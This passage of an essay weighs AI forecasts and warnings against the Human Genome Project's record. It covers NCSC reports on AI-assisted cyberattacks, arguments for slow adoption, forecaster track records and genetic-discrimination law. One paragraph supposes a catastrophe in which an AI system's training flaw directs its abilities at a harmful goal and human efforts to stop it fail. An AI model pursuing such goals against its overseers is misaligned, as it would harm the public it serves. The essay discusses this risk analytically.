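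The NCSC's report also contains good evidence against alarm. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools let them do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. The attacks are noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. A rise in familiar, preventable crimes is a serious problem, but far from a catastrophe.

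A week later the NCSC sounded more worried, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in the most advanced models had changed the risk for all organisations. Two models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The test was not an attack on a defended company, and the models that passed it may be much better than the cheap ones criminals were using in November. But a working hacking tool is likely to have effects far sooner than the genome sequence did, because an attacker needs little else.

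### The best case for expecting delay

The strongest argument for applying the genome project's lesson to AI in general comes from "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, though their argument doesn't mention genomes. They argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguished between inventing better methods, building useful products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each step has its own speed limit, and rapid progress on the first doesn't remove the limits on the others.

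Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they rearranged whole factories around many small motors and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gains from AI to come slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to learn from experience what they can trust it to do. They also warn that test scores overstate usefulness. A model that passes the bar exam can't necessarily do a lawyer's job, because that job doesn't consist of answering exam questions.

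This argument is better than simply comparing AI to the genome project because it explains the delay and covers many technologies. It is also consistent with most of the evidence from 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI solves famous problems in mathematics and still expect hospitals, courts and government offices to change slowly. METR's findings are about better methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor never said their argument depended on methods improving slowly.

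The argument is weaker where AI developers are also the main users, since an AI company can adopt its own models without persuading anybody. If using them helps the company build much better models, later products might require less adjustment from customers. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but a sufficiently capable AI system might learn to work with an office's existing forms, software and habits. Nobody has shown that AI can do this across the economy, so the possibility makes the pace of adoption uncertain but doesn't justify expecting everything to change in a year or two.

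Slow adoption also offers little protection against someone who wants to do harm. A criminal could use AI to attack a hospital even if the hospital itself takes ten years to trust an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience against such risks, which means strengthening defences and preparing to recover from attacks. The NCSC's evidence from November supports that advice, since standard precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks. That support would be weaker if future attacks exploited unknown weaknesses.

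Professional forecasters also expect a long wait. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the results it reported in June 2026, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming it happens this century. Most of these people don't have an AI company to finance, so anyone who discounts Amodei's forecasts because of his interests should give theirs more weight.

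But the institute collected the answers in April and May, before nearly all the results in mathematics and before METR's assessment. The milestone is also so demanding that an AI system that beat the best professionals in 95 percent of occupations wouldn't count. Such a system would already have transformed the economy, and a dangerous system might need to excel at only a few things. Superforecasters have also been much too cautious about AI before. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, they gave AI about a 2 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

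The record of past AI forecasts is a more direct guide than the genome project, and it also includes failures. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but it hadn't come true for programmers in general. Both men judged the technology better than they judged how quickly other people would reorganise their work around it.

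Together these records suggest heavily discounting any forecast that requires millions of people to change what they do, and applying a much smaller discount to forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a laboratory. A person could reasonably expect AI research to speed up greatly by 2028 while most people's jobs stay fairly similar.

### Why a warning differs from a promise

The medical revolution that Clinton promised depended on many steps all succeeding, from finding the right genes to persuading doctors to prescribe the drugs. If each of five steps has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 33 percent. People who promise benefits often forget to multiply these probabilities.

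Causing harm can take fewer steps than developing a medical treatment, since nobody has to show that a computer virus is safe or that it benefits patients. Harm may also come about in any of several ways. If three independent dangers each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 14 percent.

The absence of clinical trials removes one reason to doubt a warning of AI catastrophe, but it doesn't make the warning likely to be true, because a very large catastrophe would still require several steps. An AI system would need dangerous abilities, some person or flaw in its training would have to direct them at a harmful goal, and the people trying to stop it would have to fail. People also react to danger, and they have often fixed problems before they got out of control.

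Errors about harms can also do more damage. Suppose an investor will triple her money if a promise comes true and lose all of it otherwise. She needs a probability of at least 33 percent to break even, so she should invest if insiders' claims raise her estimate from 10 percent to 67, but not if they raise it only to 14. Now suppose a precaution would cost a government $1 billion and prevent half of a $100 billion disaster. The precaution is worth buying if the disaster has more than a 2 percent chance of happening, so the government should buy it even if it discounts the insiders' claims and estimates 14 percent, or ignores them and stays at 10.

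This reasoning is only as sound as the numbers used in it. Anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough disaster, and some precautions have serious downsides. A long pause in AI development, for example, might delay treatments that would save many lives. But a person who thinks AI's medical promises are mostly hype should worry less about this delay, since on her view the pause wouldn't hold back very much. It is somewhat inconsistent to dismiss forecasts of AI cures and then count those cures in full as a reason not to slow down.

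Some of the people who warn about AI have given something up to do so. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. People rarely make sacrifices like these for a claim they don't believe. They would be less likely to issue the warning if it were false, so by Bayes' rule it counts for more. But sincere people can still be wrong, as Hinton was in his forecast about radiologists.

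Only some of these forecasts come from people who build AI. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency doesn't sell AI, but it does want organisations to spend more on security, and a frightening forecast helps persuade them. The forecast has a date and a fairly clear subject, so people will be able to see by the end of 2028 whether it was right.

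### Warnings as advertising

Many critics think that AI companies' warnings are a kind of promise. A company that says its product might one day be powerful enough to end civilisation also implies that the product is powerful enough to be worth a great deal of money. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for a related habit, in which critics accept a company's grandest claims but treat them as cause for alarm instead of hope. Warnings might also persuade governments to pass complicated rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't.

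This is plausible, and a good reason to give little weight to a vague warning from a chief executive who is raising money. In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, but a call for everyone to slow down puts the leading company at little disadvantage. A company would be more convincing if it accepted a rule that hurt it more than its competitors.

However, the advertising theory doesn't explain why Anthropic publicly reported a speed-up of less than 2 when it acknowledged in a private report that the figure might be higher. It also doesn't explain why people with no shares in AI companies, or people who risked losing their shares, give similar warnings. Even if every company's warning were pure marketing, a listener would only return to the probability she had before hearing it, and she would still need to look at measurements of what the models can do.

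### What the genome leaders warned about

The genome project's leaders made promises, but they also warned of harms, mainly genetic discrimination. They feared that employers would refuse to hire people with risky variants and that health insurers would refuse to cover them. The project's American funders set aside 3 to 5 percent of their budgets to study its ethical, legal and social effects. In February 2000 Clinton banned federal agencies from using genetic information to decide whom to hire or promote. In his White House speech that June, Venter spoke of ending cancer deaths and also said he was concerned that some people would use the new knowledge to discriminate.

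In 2001 a federal agency sued the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway for secretly testing workers who had reported wrist injuries, to see whether they carried a genetic variant linked to nerve problems. The railway settled in 2002 for $2.2 million. But well-documented cases like this were rare, and many of the worries were about what insurers might do once genetic tests became cheap.

Congress acted much more slowly than the warnings warranted. Members introduced the first bill in 1995, but President George W. Bush didn't sign the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act until May 2008, after the Senate passed it 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1. The law bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide eligibility, and bars employers with 15 or more workers from using it in employment decisions. It doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, so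 people with a BRCA mutation can still have trouble buying these in most states.

The mass discrimination that people feared hasn't happened. Workers file only a few hundred complaints a year under the law, a tiny share of all workplace discrimination complaints. The warning may have been exaggerated, or the law may have worked. It's hard to tell which, because insurers also had little use for tests that predicted common diseases so poorly, and since 2014 another law has stopped them from charging most people more for being sick. Unlike a promise of a cure, a warning will often look exaggerated afterwards if people act on it and prevent the harm.

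The leaders also stood to benefit from the law they asked for, because researchers needed hundreds of thousands of volunteers, and people who feared losing their insurance might refuse to give DNA. Collins also had good reasons to want protection for patients. The risk was real and the law was sensible, even though the benefit to his field would count against him under the theory that AI warnings are advertising.

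The warnings did not cover data theft. In 2023 hackers used stolen passwords to get into accounts at the testing company 23andMe and obtained information about 6.9 million customers. They advertised lists of people with Jewish or Chinese ancestry for sale. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 did not prevent this because it applied only to employers and insurers.
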